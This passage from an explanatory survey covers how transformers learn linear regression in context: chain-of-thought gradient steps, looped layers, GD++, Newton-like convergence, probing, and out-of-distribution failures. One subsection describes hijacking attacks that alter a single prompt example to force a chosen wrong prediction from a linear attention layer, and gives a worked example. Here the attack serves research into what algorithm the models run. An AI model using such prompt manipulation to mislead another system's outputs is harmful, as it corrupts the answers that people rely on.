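The number of unknowns, d, affects the loss only through the factor d/2, and each step divides the loss by a constant, so the number of steps needs to grow only with log d. With η = 0.5, getting the loss below 1/d takes 10 steps for 1,000 unknowns and 20 for a million. Huang and colleagues note that with a constant step size, the number of steps must grow in proportion to log d.

The formal version of their theorem assumes that n is proportional to d(log d)⁵, which for 1,000 unknowns is about 16 million examples if the constant is 1. With that many examples, a single step with the ideal step size reduces the loss from 500 to about 0.03. A chain with a step size of 0.4 would need ten steps to do better. The proved gap is therefore mainly about what happens as d increases. The loss after one step eventually grows without limit, while the loss with a chain of thought goes to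 zero.

The gap is easier to see with fewer examples, but the chain has to be longer. By chance, the inputs in a short prompt vary much less in some directions than in others. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, gives the range of λ for large problems with a fixed number of examples per unknown. The last column of the table shows how many steps of size 0.4 it takes to remove 99 per cent of the squared error in the slowest direction.

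| Examples per unknown | Smallest λ | Largest λ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 66 |
| 1.1 | 0.002 | 3.82 | 2,657 |

Least squares recovers w exactly in every row. Gradient descent eventually does too, but it needs a very long chain of thought when there are barely more examples than unknowns.

The same problem arises when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In the introduction's example, most of the error in the slow direction remained after 12 steps. A model that writes out its steps can continue past 12, but it needs about 460 to reduce that error to 1 per cent of its starting value.

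### What training finds

For training, Huang and colleagues compute the gradient-descent estimates for each prompt in advance and place them in the chain, so the layer doesn't read its own estimates. The layer must predict the next estimate from each one, and the true w from the last. They prove that gradient flow on this loss brings the layer's weights almost to the constructed ones. It brings the loss below ε in time proportional to log d + log(1/ε), for any ε above a limit that shrinks as a power of 1/d.

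The proof relies on S being close to the identity, so that training in one direction hardly affects the others. Each direction first gets close to its target independently. The d small errors left over can still add up to a large one, but near the target the disturbances between directions are proportional to the remaining errors, so both disappear together.

In use, the trained layer reads its own estimates, so its mistakes could build up. But each gradient step also shrinks earlier mistakes. If each step shrinks them to 60 per cent of their size, a small mistake repeated at every step adds up to at most 2.5 times its size. Huang and colleagues proved that the total stays small in their setting.

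The theorem assumes that all weights the construction doesn't use start at zero, and that one weight it does use stays fixed at −1. The experiments dropped these restrictions and started from random weights. They used 10 unknowns, 20 examples and a step size of 0.4, and trained for 750 updates of 1,000 prompts each. The weights still converged to the constructed pattern, apart from a scale factor that cancels out.

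With 10 written steps, the loss was close to zero, far below 1.77, the lowest possible without them. It fell further as the number of steps rose to 40. The table above suggests why. With two examples per unknown, 11 gradient steps leave about 46 per cent of the squared error in the slowest direction, while 41 leave about 6 per cent. Few directions are that slow, so the total loss can be small even while much of the error in the slowest direction remains.

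### Inputs with a different covariance

In the previous section, doubling the inputs made the single layer's estimate approach 4w instead of w. Writing out each gradient step corrects this. Doubled inputs have variance 4, so with a step size of 0.4 each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The estimate overshoots w at every step but still converges to it. The examples in the prompt determine the value it converges to, and the trained step size affects only how fast it converges.

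This works only if ηλ stays between 0 and 2. With a step size of 0.4, the variances must therefore be below 5. Tripling the inputs raises a variance of 1 to 9, and the error then grows by a factor of 2.6 with every step, so a longer chain makes the answer worse. Huang and colleagues proved that the trained layer succeeds when all the variances keep some distance from both limits, again given enough examples and a number of steps proportional to log d. The chain can also be longer than in training. In experiments with 10 different covariance matrices within this range, the loss fell as the chain grew longer and came close to zero.

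### Repeating the layer without writing

A looped transformer can take the same steps without a chain of thought. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, applied one linear attention layer L times to a prompt that ended with a query. Each round updates the examples' outputs, as in the previous section, and the next round works with the remainders. L rounds carry out L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and the estimate of w never appears as a token.

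The training target is only the correct answer to the query, not the intermediate steps, so the result is stronger in one respect than that of Huang and colleagues. But Gatmiry and colleagues fix most of the layer's weights in advance. In their convergence theorem, every setting of the remaining weights gives some form of preconditioned gradient descent, so training only has to find the preconditioner. They prove that the best one is close to the inverse of the input covariance if the prompts are long enough.

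The theorem about the best weights applies only to extremely long prompts. For 10 unknowns and five rounds, it requires about 17 trillion examples, and even then it guarantees only a loss of at most 1. One gradient step on a prompt of that length would have a loss below 10⁻¹¹. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) also notes that the required number of examples grows exponentially with the number of rounds. It shows that looped transformers don't need exponentially many examples if the examples are well conditioned, meaning that κ, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, is not too large. On a closely related task, the error after T rounds is at most proportional to exp(−T/2κ), so the number of rounds needed to reach a given error grows at most in proportion to κ.

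Huang and colleagues improved the training result for isotropic inputs by estimating the averages of powers of S more precisely. The number of examples now has to grow only as L²d(log d)². For the same 10 unknowns and five rounds this is about 1,300, ignoring constants. The loss can fall to roughly

(L²d(log d)²/n)ᴸ

which shrinks quickly as L increases. (The proof includes an extra factor of d that the theorem leaves out.) This established that repeating the layer can beat a single step, which the earlier bound had not shown.

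The looped model's guaranteed training time grows as a power of d divided by the target loss, which is longer than the logarithmic time with a chain of thought, because the looped model receives feedback only on its final answer. Suppose a layer with ten rounds has learned half the ideal step size. With plenty of examples, each round halves the error, so the final squared error is about a millionth of its starting value and training has little left to correct. With a chain of thought, the target at every step would still reveal that the step size is wrong.

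In the experiments, looped models did much better than these bounds suggest. With 10 unknowns, one layer repeated L times reached about the same loss as L separate layers. Models trained with two or five rounds kept improving when run for more rounds than in training, including on inputs with a different covariance. With five unknowns, the learned preconditioner came close to the ideal one even when the prompt had fewer examples than unknowns.

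### Removing the teacher

Because training supplies the gradient-descent estimates, the chain-of-thought result shows that the layer can learn to imitate gradient descent, but not that it would arrive at gradient descent without them. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026) tests this by adding a second stage of training. After the layer has learned to take gradient steps, it writes its own chain, and the target for every step is the true w.

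The layer then switches to a faster algorithm, the Heavy-Ball method. This adds to each gradient step a fraction of the previous change:

v_new = v − α(gradient at v) + β(v − v_previous)

In directions with low variance, successive steps point the same way, so the extra term speeds up progress, much as a ball gains speed rolling down a valley. The method needs the estimate before the last one, which is still in the chain of thought. To find it, the layer needs to know each estimate's position in the chain. When Cai and Cao removed the positional encodings, the layer performed about as well as ordinary gradient descent.

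They also had to use prompts in which the number of examples is proportional to the number of unknowns. With the much longer prompts of Huang and colleagues, S is nearly the identity, so the Heavy-Ball method is no faster than gradient descent. In experiments with 12 and 16 unknowns and two examples per unknown, the layer trained in both stages closely matched a well-tuned Heavy-Ball method over 24 steps. A layer trained only in the first stage performed like gradient descent.

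Training still had to start with the teacher. When Cai and Cao skipped the first stage and began the second from random weights, the gradients became infinite or undefined, and a lower learning rate only delayed this. Layers trained this way can therefore go beyond the algorithm they were taught, but in these experiments they didn't learn one without the teacher.

The accompanying theorem is weaker than the experiments, because it covers a number of steps that grows only as the fourth root of log d. Ignoring constants, the problem would need more than a trillion unknowns for the theorem to guarantee that the squared difference from the Heavy-Ball estimates is at most 10 per cent of those estimates' squared error.

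### Vectors as tokens, and only one layer

In these studies, each written token holds a vector of d real numbers, whereas a language model chooses each token from a finite vocabulary. In this respect the method resembles Coconut, which feeds vectors back into the network, more than ordinary chain of thought. Writing ten weights as decimal text would take dozens of tokens per step, and a model would need more layers to turn the digits back into a vector.

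Rounding would probably do little harm. Rounding each weight to two decimal places would add an error of at most 0.005 per step. With a step size of 0.4 and well-conditioned inputs, these errors would add up to about 0.0125 at most. The harder part would be learning to do the arithmetic on digits, which none of these experiments tested.

The gap between answering at once and writing out steps doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike most of the limits in the sections on circuits, but the result covers only one layer of linear attention with no feed-forward network. Such a layer fails when it answers at once because it can take only one gradient step. Gatmiry and colleagues got the same kind of improvement by repeating the layer without writing anything. A deeper network can also take several steps before it answers. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer wrote no intermediate estimates,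 yet its error was far smaller than that of the best single linear layer.

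## Deep transformers trained on regression: gradient descent, Newton's method or neither

Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.0006 with 40 examples. Twelve plain gradient steps with the best fixed step size would leave an error of about 0.01, by a rough calculation from the Marchenko–Pastur law. So the network probably does more than take one plain gradient step per layer. Researchers who trained similar networks on the same kind of task have variously compared them to textbook regression, a modified form of gradient descent, and Newton's method.

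### Which textbook method the predictions resemble

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, compared a transformer's predictions with those of standard methods. Their main model had 16 layers and received up to 40 noiseless examples of a problem with 8 unknowns. They measured the average squared difference between two methods' predictions for the same prompt. Because the model never outputs its estimate of w, they also fitted a weight vector to its predictions on many queries and measured how far this vector was from each standard method's weight vector.

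By both measures, the transformer was very close to least squares for almost any number of examples, and much further from a single gradient step and from averaging the nearest examples. With fewer than 8 examples, its predictions agreed with the shortest weight vector that fits them, as those of least squares do. Garg and colleagues had found the same thing by measuring the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which pointed in almost the same direction as the part of w that the examples determine.

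The choice of the shortest vector follows from the training data. The hidden weights came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the shortest vector is the average of all the vectors that fit the examples, and it gives the lowest expected squared error. When the outputs contain noise with variance σ² and the weights have variance τ², the best ridge penalty is σ²/τ². Akyürek and colleagues varied both and found that the transformer always matched ridge regression most closely at the optimal penalty. But any network that minimised the training loss well enough would give the same results, whatever it did internally.

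Smaller networks are more revealing because they can't reach the best solution. On data without noise, models with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. A ridge penalty serves no purpose without noise, but any iterative method that stops early gives a similar result. Its estimate is still too small in directions where the inputs vary little, which is also where a ridge penalty shrinks the estimate most. A shallow network would therefore look like ridge regression whether it ran a few steps of gradient descent or a few rounds of Newton's method.

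### Gradient descent with changing inputs

Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with several layers of linear attention. These networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, because the layers changed the inputs as well as the outputs.

The researchers call this algorithm GD++. Write A for XᵀX, as in the introduction. In each layer, every example takes part in a gradient step, and its input x becomes

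x − γAx

where γ is a trained number. The query changes in the same way. One attention head can do this along with the gradient step, because Ax is the sum of the vectors xᵢ(xᵢ·x), which are inputs weighted by scores. The remainders of the outputs are still a linear function of the new inputs, so the next layer can take an ordinary gradient step on the new data.

That step is more effective because the new inputs are more even across directions. Where A has the value λ in some direction, the new inputs have the value λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, values of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio drops from 4 to about 1.8, so one step size suits both directions fairly well. Networks trained on prompts with 25 examples learned a γ of 0.099. A slightly larger γ would have made the inputs of some prompts far more uneven.

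When the network applied the same layer twice, von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce its predictions using GD++ with one step size and one value of γ. Averaging the trained weights with those of a hand-built GD++ layer left the performance unchanged. For a network with five different layers, GD++ matched the predictions almost perfectly when each layer had its own step size and γ. But averaging this network's weights with the hand-built ones increased the loss, except in some training runs. The researchers suspect that a change of scale in one layer can cancel a change in another, so different weights can compute the same thing. They did not find a correction that solved the problem. A 12-layer network with feed-forward parts and four linear attention heads per layer also behaved much like GD++.

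### Newton's method on two examples

Each round of Newton iteration replaces M, the guess for the inverse of A, with 2M − MAM, and the estimate of the weights is MXᵀy. For the introduction's examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), A is 5 and Xᵀy is 10, so the estimate is 10M. Starting from M = 0.1 gives the same first estimate as a gradient step of size 0.1:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's M | Newton's estimate |
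|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1.75 | 0.1875 | 1.875 |
| Fourth | 1.875 | 0.1992 | 1.992 |

The true weight is 2, so the relative error of gradient descent falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, while that of Newton's method falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256.

Gradient descent also reaches 1.875, at its fourth step, and 1.992, at its eighth, so Newton's four estimates are exactly those of gradient descent after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. The same is true with any number of unknowns if M starts as the step size times the identity matrix. We therefore can't tell the two methods apart from a single layer's predictions, because three rounds of Newton's method give the same predictions as eight gradient steps. We can tell them apart only by how fast the equivalent number of gradient steps grows from layer to layer.

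### Counting steps layer by layer

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues measured this growth in a 12-layer model with the same design and training as Garg and colleagues' model. To get predictions from an intermediate layer, they froze the network and trained a new output step for that layer. The predictions improved from one layer to the next.

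They then compared each layer with standard algorithms. For each prompt, they listed the errors that a layer or algorithm made after one example, two examples and so on up to 40. They defined the similarity of a layer and an algorithm as the cosine of the angle between their lists of errors, treated as vectors, averaged over many prompts. A similarity of 1 means that the errors are proportional on every prompt, as errors of 0.4 and −0.2 are to errors of 0.2 and −0.1, so the measure ignores the overall size of the errors. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps at which each algorithm was most similar to it.

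The table gives these numbers for four layers. Conjugate gradient is a faster relative of gradient descent that uses its previous directions to choose the next one.

| Layer | Newton rounds | Conjugate gradient steps | Gradient descent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 | 250 |
| 9 | 20 | 40 | 900 |

The larger step counts are approximate, because many neighbouring values fit almost equally well and the researchers tried gradient descent only at every 50th step. With each layer, the matching number of Newton rounds rises by three, while the matching number of gradient steps roughly triples. After layer 9 there is little left to improve, because the predictions are almost the same as those of least squares. Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformer converges about as fast as Newton's method and exponentially faster than gradient descent. They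 found the same pattern when they added noise to the outputs, and a similar one in models with a single head per layer. A 24-layer model also converged at a Newton-like rate.

To check the measure, they also trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same task. Its predictions were as good after the first of its ten layers as after the last. Its errors were most similar to those of a form of gradient descent that uses each example once, in order. So the measure does not match every network that learns regression to Newton's method.

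The similarity scores hardly favour Newton's method. In the last layer, the best score for similarity of errors was 0.994 for Newton's method and 0.987 for gradient descent. When the researchers compared fitted weight vectors instead, gradient descent scored slightly higher, at 0.978 against 0.974. Their case for Newton's method therefore depends on the number of steps rather than on how closely either algorithm matches the transformer.

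The figure of three rounds per layer also depends on the starting guess. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of A instead of a multiple of the identity matrix, which keeps M stable when there are fewer examples than unknowns. But this guess is poor in directions where the inputs vary little, and correcting it there takes about twice as many rounds. Three of their rounds therefore do about as much as one and a half rounds of the version in the worked example, which would multiply the number of gradient steps by 2.8. (Their formula puts the multiple exactly at the point where the method breaks down. With one unknown, M would become zero after the first round, though any smaller multiple works.)

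Fu and colleagues claim that the transformer runs some second-order method, not necessarily this particular iteration. A second-order method uses the gradient and the curvature of the error, which is how quickly the gradient changes. For squared error, A describes the curvature. BFGS, which builds an approximate inverse of A from successive gradients, also advanced by a roughly constant number of steps per layer. Conjugate gradient, which needs only gradients, matched layer 9 after about 40 steps. That is still far more than nine, but the gap is much smaller than for plain gradient descent.

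### Inputs with very unequal variance

Gradient descent and Newton's method differ more when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, because the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to κ, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, while the number of Newton rounds grows only with log κ. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. They chose the directions at random for each prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could equalize the variances.

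Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge on these prompts. The transformer still solved them with 12 layers, and its last layers again resembled about 21 rounds of Newton's method. Between layers 4 and 7, the number of rounds that matched best rose from about 5 to 18, or slightly more than four per layer. This is the test suggested in the introduction, and the result makes it very unlikely that each layer performs one plain gradient step.

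It doesn't rule out GD++, because GD++ doesn't use the same A throughout. After k plain gradient steps, the formula for the remaining error contains powers of A up to k. After k rounds of Newton's method, it contains powers up to 2ᵏ if M started as a multiple of the identity. Each layer of GD++ changes the inputs, so the second layer works with a matrix that already contains the third power of A, and the third layer with one that contains the ninth. Five layers reach the 121st power, compared with the fifth for plain gradient descent. High powers alone don't guarantee fast convergence, since their coefficients must also be right, and GD++ has only two adjustable numbers per layer to set them. Still, exponential growth from layer to layer isn't specific to Newton's method, and Fu and colleagues didn't include GD++ in their comparison.

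GD++ is arguably a second-order method too. It multiplies the inputs by a matrix that depends on A, and von Oswald and colleagues note that this resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse of A. To support their own view, Fu and colleagues cite a later result by Max Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton iteration by approximating the inverse implicitly. The result supports the view of von Oswald and colleagues equally well. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call a gradient step with a correction for curvature "gradient descent".

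Fu and colleagues point out that repeating a step with a fixed preconditioner still shrinks the error by only a constant factor each time. But they also say that Ahn and colleagues showed transformers can learn a preconditioner that adapts to the data in the prompt. A preconditioner that improved from layer to layer would play the same role as M in Newton's method.

### Weights that run other algorithms

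Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k rounds of Newton's method with k + 8 layers. Three layers prepare the starting guess and five turn the final M into a prediction. With 20 unknowns, M contains 400 numbers, but the construction doesn't need vectors of that size because no position ever stores M. The position of each input x stores x and the product Mx, which has 20 numbers. One round has to turn Mx into

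2Mx − MAMx

and the last term equals the sum of the vectors Mxⱼ(Mxⱼ·x) over the examples. Attention can compute this sum by using Mxⱼ as both key and value.

The embedding dimension that the construction requires fits the experiments, but the depth doesn't. Models with one head per layer learned to match least squares on 20 unknowns with an embedding dimension of 32 or 64, but not with smaller ones. Akyürek and colleagues similarly found that a dimension of 16 was about enough for 8 unknowns and 32 for 16. However, a 12-layer model built this way could run only four rounds of Newton's method, while the trained model matched about 20. An earlier construction by Angeliki Giannou and colleagues needed 13 layers per round. The newer construction also leaves out the causal mask and replaces the softmax with ReLU. It shows that a transformer can express Newton's method efficiently, but the trained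 network must be doing something else, or doing it more compactly.

Akyürek and colleagues gave constructions for a gradient step on one example and for an exact form of ridge regression. The exact method never has to converge, because it adds the examples one at a time and corrects the inverse after each. If P is the current inverse, the new example x changes it to

P − (Px)(Px)ᵀ / (1 + x·Px)

With a penalty of 1 and inputs 1 and 2, P starts at 1 and becomes 1/2 and then 1/6. Multiplying 1/6 by Xᵀy = 10 gives 1.67, the ridge estimate from the introduction. But each update needs the previous one and takes at least one layer, so 40 examples would take at least 40 layers. The 16-layer model therefore can't have been using this construction, even though its answers agreed with ridge regression.

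Transformers can also learn methods for other problems. Garg and colleagues trained a separate model on linear functions in which only 3 of the 20 weights were nonzero. It did better than least squares and about as well as the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to zero. Another model learned decision trees from 100 examples, and standard tree-learning methods given the same number were not competitive. Neither plain gradient steps on a linear model nor inverting A would achieve this. Yu Bai and colleagues proved in 2023 that transformers can use gradient descent to implement a range of learning algorithms, including ridge regression and the Lasso, and can select an algorithm to suit the prompt.

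### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Equal final predictions don't show that the 16-layer model implements least squares, because gradient descent, Newton's method and every other procedure that converges to the same answer would give those predictions too. Akyürek and colleagues recognise this and separate the question of what a network computes from how it computes it.

To investigate how, they froze a transformer trained on problems with 4 unknowns and trained a small network, called a probe, to recover intermediate values from the vectors in each layer. The probe could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. For comparison, they trained a transformer on prompts that all had the same hidden weights, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes did much worse at recovering Xᵀy from that model.

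The order makes sense, because computing the weights requires Xᵀy. But gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use Xᵀy, so finding it doesn't favour any of them. Finding M, or the products Mx, would identify Newton's method, but neither this study nor that of Fu and colleagues looked for them. Nonlinear probes also worked much better than linear ones, which means that the network stores these values differently from the constructions.

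Finding the right intermediate values with a probe could still be misleading, because the network may never use them. Fu and colleagues' layer-by-layer predictions have a similar weakness, because they come from a new output step trained for each layer. A good prediction from layer 5 shows that its vectors contain enough information to make that prediction, but layer 6 may use other information.

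Causal evidence would require changing an intermediate value and checking whether later layers respond as the algorithm would. If someone overwrote the current estimate halfway through, a network that stores its estimate and compares it with the original examples at every step would recover, because gradient descent on squared error reaches the same answer from any starting point if the examples determine the weights. The layers of von Oswald and colleagues store only what is left of each output after subtracting the current prediction. If someone changed those values, later layers would fit the altered data and never recover. Both networks run gradient descent and give the same answers without intervention, so anyone claiming that a network "implements gradient descent" has to specify which values it stores and where.

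None of these studies carried out such a test on a deep network. Von Oswald and colleagues came closest by comparing weights. For one layer, or one layer applied repeatedly, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, which is stronger evidence than any comparison of predictions. For five different layers, only the predictions matched. Their networks also lacked the softmax used in the 12-layer model that Fu and colleagues studied, so GD++ may describe one kind of network well and the other poorly. The evidence on the softmax model supports only the weaker conclusion that its predictions improve much faster than they would with one plain gradient step per layer, at a rate that fits Newton's method but also fits other methods.

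## Regression on data unlike the training data

Least squares recovers the hidden weights from any noiseless prompt that contains enough independent examples, whatever the size or direction of the inputs. A transformer that runs least squares should therefore keep working when prompts differ from those in training, while one that has only learned a good approximation for its training prompts may fail.

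A transformer's failure on data unlike its training data is evidence that it isn't running a particular algorithm only if that algorithm would have succeeded on the same data. Gradient descent with a fixed step size, for example, diverges if the inputs become too large. Scaling only the outputs avoids this problem. If every output becomes ten times larger, gradient descent from zero, Newton's method and least squares all give an estimate ten times larger. Their squared error grows by a factor of 100, and their relative error stays the same.

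### Ten times larger targets

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, using problems with 20 examples, five unknowns and no noise. They rescaled the inputs of every problem so that gradient descent with one fixed step size always converges. They trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on these problems and tested it with hidden weights ten times larger than in training. Its squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, a million times more than is possible with the algorithms above.

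They also trained models with up to 64 layers to measure how precise a transformer can become on familiar problems. At first, each added layer reduced the error faster than a step of gradient descent does, which agrees with the findings of Fu and colleagues. But 64 layers did hardly better than 32, and the squared error stopped falling near 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent continues almost to 10⁻¹⁴, the approximate limit set by rounding with 32-bit numbers. A squared error of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical error of 0.0001, which would rarely matter with noisy data but can matter in a climate simulation. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, an earlier paper by largely the same group, found that the error stopped falling at 10⁻⁵, so the architecture doesn't set a fixed limit.

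To find the cause, Liu and colleagues split gradient descent into copying values between positions, applying a fixed matrix, and multiplying two values from the data. Two-layer transformers learned the first two operations with a squared error of 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. They proved that a single softmax layer with one head can't square its inputs exactly. It can approximate the square over some range, but an approximation that fits values between −3 and 3 can be far off at 30, which may also explain the failure on larger targets.

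Their alternative architecture, BaseConv, has multiplication built in. It mixes the positions with trained filters and multiplies the result by another transformed copy of the input. With weights set by hand, it runs gradient descent with a squared error of about 10⁻¹³. But when the researchers trained it only on the correct answers, it did as poorly as a transformer.

They therefore gave it the easier task of outputting the gradient for a given set of examples and a given estimate. Ordinary training still stalled, because each update used a random batch of problems and the differences between batches obscured the small corrections still needed. The researchers adjusted the learning rate according to how well the gradients from different batches agreed, and averaged successive updates. With this method, a three-layer BaseConv and a three-layer model with linear attention both learned the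 gradient with a squared error of about 10⁻¹³. An ordinary program then called each model repeatedly and updated the estimate, reducing the squared error on the regression problem to about 10⁻¹².

On unfamiliar targets, BaseConv's error grew 10,000 times less than the transformer's. The linear attention model could compute the gradient exactly with the right weights, but after training it generalised almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged. The researchers also trained models to take up to four steps at once, but none learned the whole algorithm from the answers alone.

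### Directions that training never covered

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) changed the direction of the inputs instead of the size of the outputs. They trained a transformer on noiseless prompts with 40 examples and 20 unknowns, as Garg and colleagues had, but drew all the inputs from a randomly chosen ten-dimensional subspace. The model did well on new prompts from this subspace and badly on prompts from the ten directions perpendicular to it, whereas least squares works equally well on both.

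This is a severe test because the gradient contains no information about how the network should read a direction that never occurs in training. A network could run a perfect solver on the training directions and still fail on the others because it reads them wrongly. To check one version of this idea, Hill and colleagues compared the transformer with least squares applied only to the part of each input that lies in the training directions. The transformer's errors didn't match that method's either.

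They found very similar results when they restricted the hidden weights w to a subspace and left the inputs unrestricted. The network then sees every input direction in training. But if w always lies in the same 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space, the part of each input outside that subspace has no effect on the output, and the best predictor ignores it. That predictor needs only 10 examples instead of 20, but it must fail when w lies outside the subspace.

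*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern with cosine functions. A model trained only on multiples of cos(πx) got worse as the test functions included more of cos(2πx) and cos(3πx). In another setting, the model had negligible error even on functions with zero probability in training. The paper suggests that this was because these functions were combinations of ones the training data covered. Models may therefore generalize much better to new combinations of familiar components than to functions with new components.

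Hill and colleagues also report that, on prompts like those in training, least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer once there were more than 20 examples. This comparison makes the transformer look worse than it is, because without noise only rounding limits least squares, and even a small error is large by comparison. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling on transformers' accuracy.

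The researchers found a pattern inside the network that indicates whether a prompt is familiar. They took the last layer's vectors for each prompt and computed the main directions in which these vectors vary. The first two directions were nearly the same across familiar prompts. A test based on this pattern accepted 94 per cent of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19 per cent of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a model trained on all 20 directions, the test accepted more than 90 per cent of both. Prompts that fitted the pattern better also had lower errors, so a poor fit could serve as a warning, although it doesn't explain what goes wrong.

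### Attacks that should work on both

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, looked for hijacking attacks, which change a few of the examples in a prompt to make a model give a particular wrong answer. If two models run the same algorithm, the same changes should mislead both.

The layer from the worked example in the section on one gradient step shows how such an attack works. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.2, it predicts 3. Suppose an attacker wants the answer 9. Changing the second example to (2, 14) achieves this:

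(0.2/2) × (2 × 1 × 3 + 14 × 2 × 3) = 0.1 × 90 = 9

Least squares would estimate a weight of (2 + 28)/5 = 6 from the altered examples and predict 18. The attack changes the predictions of both methods but reaches its target with only one. Anwar and colleagues proved that changing a single example is always enough to hijack a trained linear attention layer. Least squares is also easy to mislead, because its prediction is linear in the outputs too.

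The researchers applied attacks designed for the linear layer to softmax transformers of several depths, trained on regression problems with 20 unknowns and 40 examples. The attacks increased the transformers' errors but didn't make them produce the chosen answers. This is good evidence that the transformers don't perform a single gradient step, but the accuracy of deep transformers had already made that unlikely. The researchers didn't test attacks designed for many gradient steps, GD++ or Newton's method.

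On prompts altered to attack least squares, some of the transformers made predictions similar to those of least squares, but others did not. The predictions differed much more on prompts altered to attack the transformers. The gap also widened as the attack's chosen answer moved further from the true one. The transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses that least squares lacks. But an attack searches for the prompts where a network is weakest, so it would also expose small flaws in a network that otherwise approximates least squares well.

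Attacks also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, although they transferred well between models with three or six layers. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large models may learn different algorithms from the same training, but acknowledge that the models could instead run one algorithm in different forms. Either way, two equally accurate transformers can fail the transfer test, which weakens a failed transfer as evidence against least squares.

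What a transformer learns also depends on its training prompts. After training on attacks that changed three examples, the models could often resist attacks that changed seven, while ordinary least squares has no resistance to such attacks.

### Why the small linear models passed

Earlier tests by von Oswald and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their single linear layer still tracked one gradient step when the inputs or hidden weights were larger than in training, and their deeper linear networks also tracked GD++.

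But to pass this test, the networks only had to get worse in the same way as gradient descent, whose step size the researchers had tuned for the training inputs. The early tests also changed only the scale of the data, without adding new directions. Hill and colleagues instead compared their transformer with a method that works at any scale and in any direction.

The networks also differed in that linear attention multiplies values exactly, while softmax attention only approximates the product. But the linear attention model of Liu and colleagues generalised badly, so exact multiplication is not enough. Its weights may have contained small errors that hardly mattered in training. The output of a linear attention layer can contain products of three values from the tokens, so an unwanted term with y³ grows a thousandfold when y grows tenfold. Such a term would show up in a comparison at a precision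 of 10⁻¹³ but might not at ordinary precision.

### Two Bayesian predictors

Another approach starts from the training data instead of a textbook algorithm. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible w before the prompt provides any examples. It then raises the probability of the values of w that fit the examples and predicts with the average of all values, weighted by probability. If the prior matches the distribution of training tasks, no other predictor has a lower expected squared error on those tasks.

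Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used this idea to distinguish memorizing from learning. They drew a fixed set of M hidden vectors, w₁ to w_M, from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. They trained the model using only these vectors, with new inputs and noise in every prompt, then tested it on hidden vectors not used in training.

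If only the M training tasks are possible, the best estimate is

v = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−E(wᵢ)/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−E(wⱼ)/σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and E is the error from the introduction, half the sum of squared errors on the examples. The weights pᵢ are a softmax over the stored tasks, and tasks that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. If the task can instead be any vector drawn from the normal distribution, ridge regression with penalty λ = σ² gives the best estimate.

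Suppose that training used only the weights 1 and 2.5, that σ² is 0.25, and that the true weight in the prompt is 2.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2.5 | Memorizing estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 2.23 | 1.60 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 0.0006 | 0.9994 | 2.50 | 1.90 |

With more examples, the ridge estimate gets closer to 2, but the memorizing predictor puts almost all its probability on 2.5 because it is limited to the tasks it has stored.

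### How many tasks it takes

The main model of Raventós and colleagues had eight layers and learned problems with 8 unknowns and up to 16 examples. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor's did.

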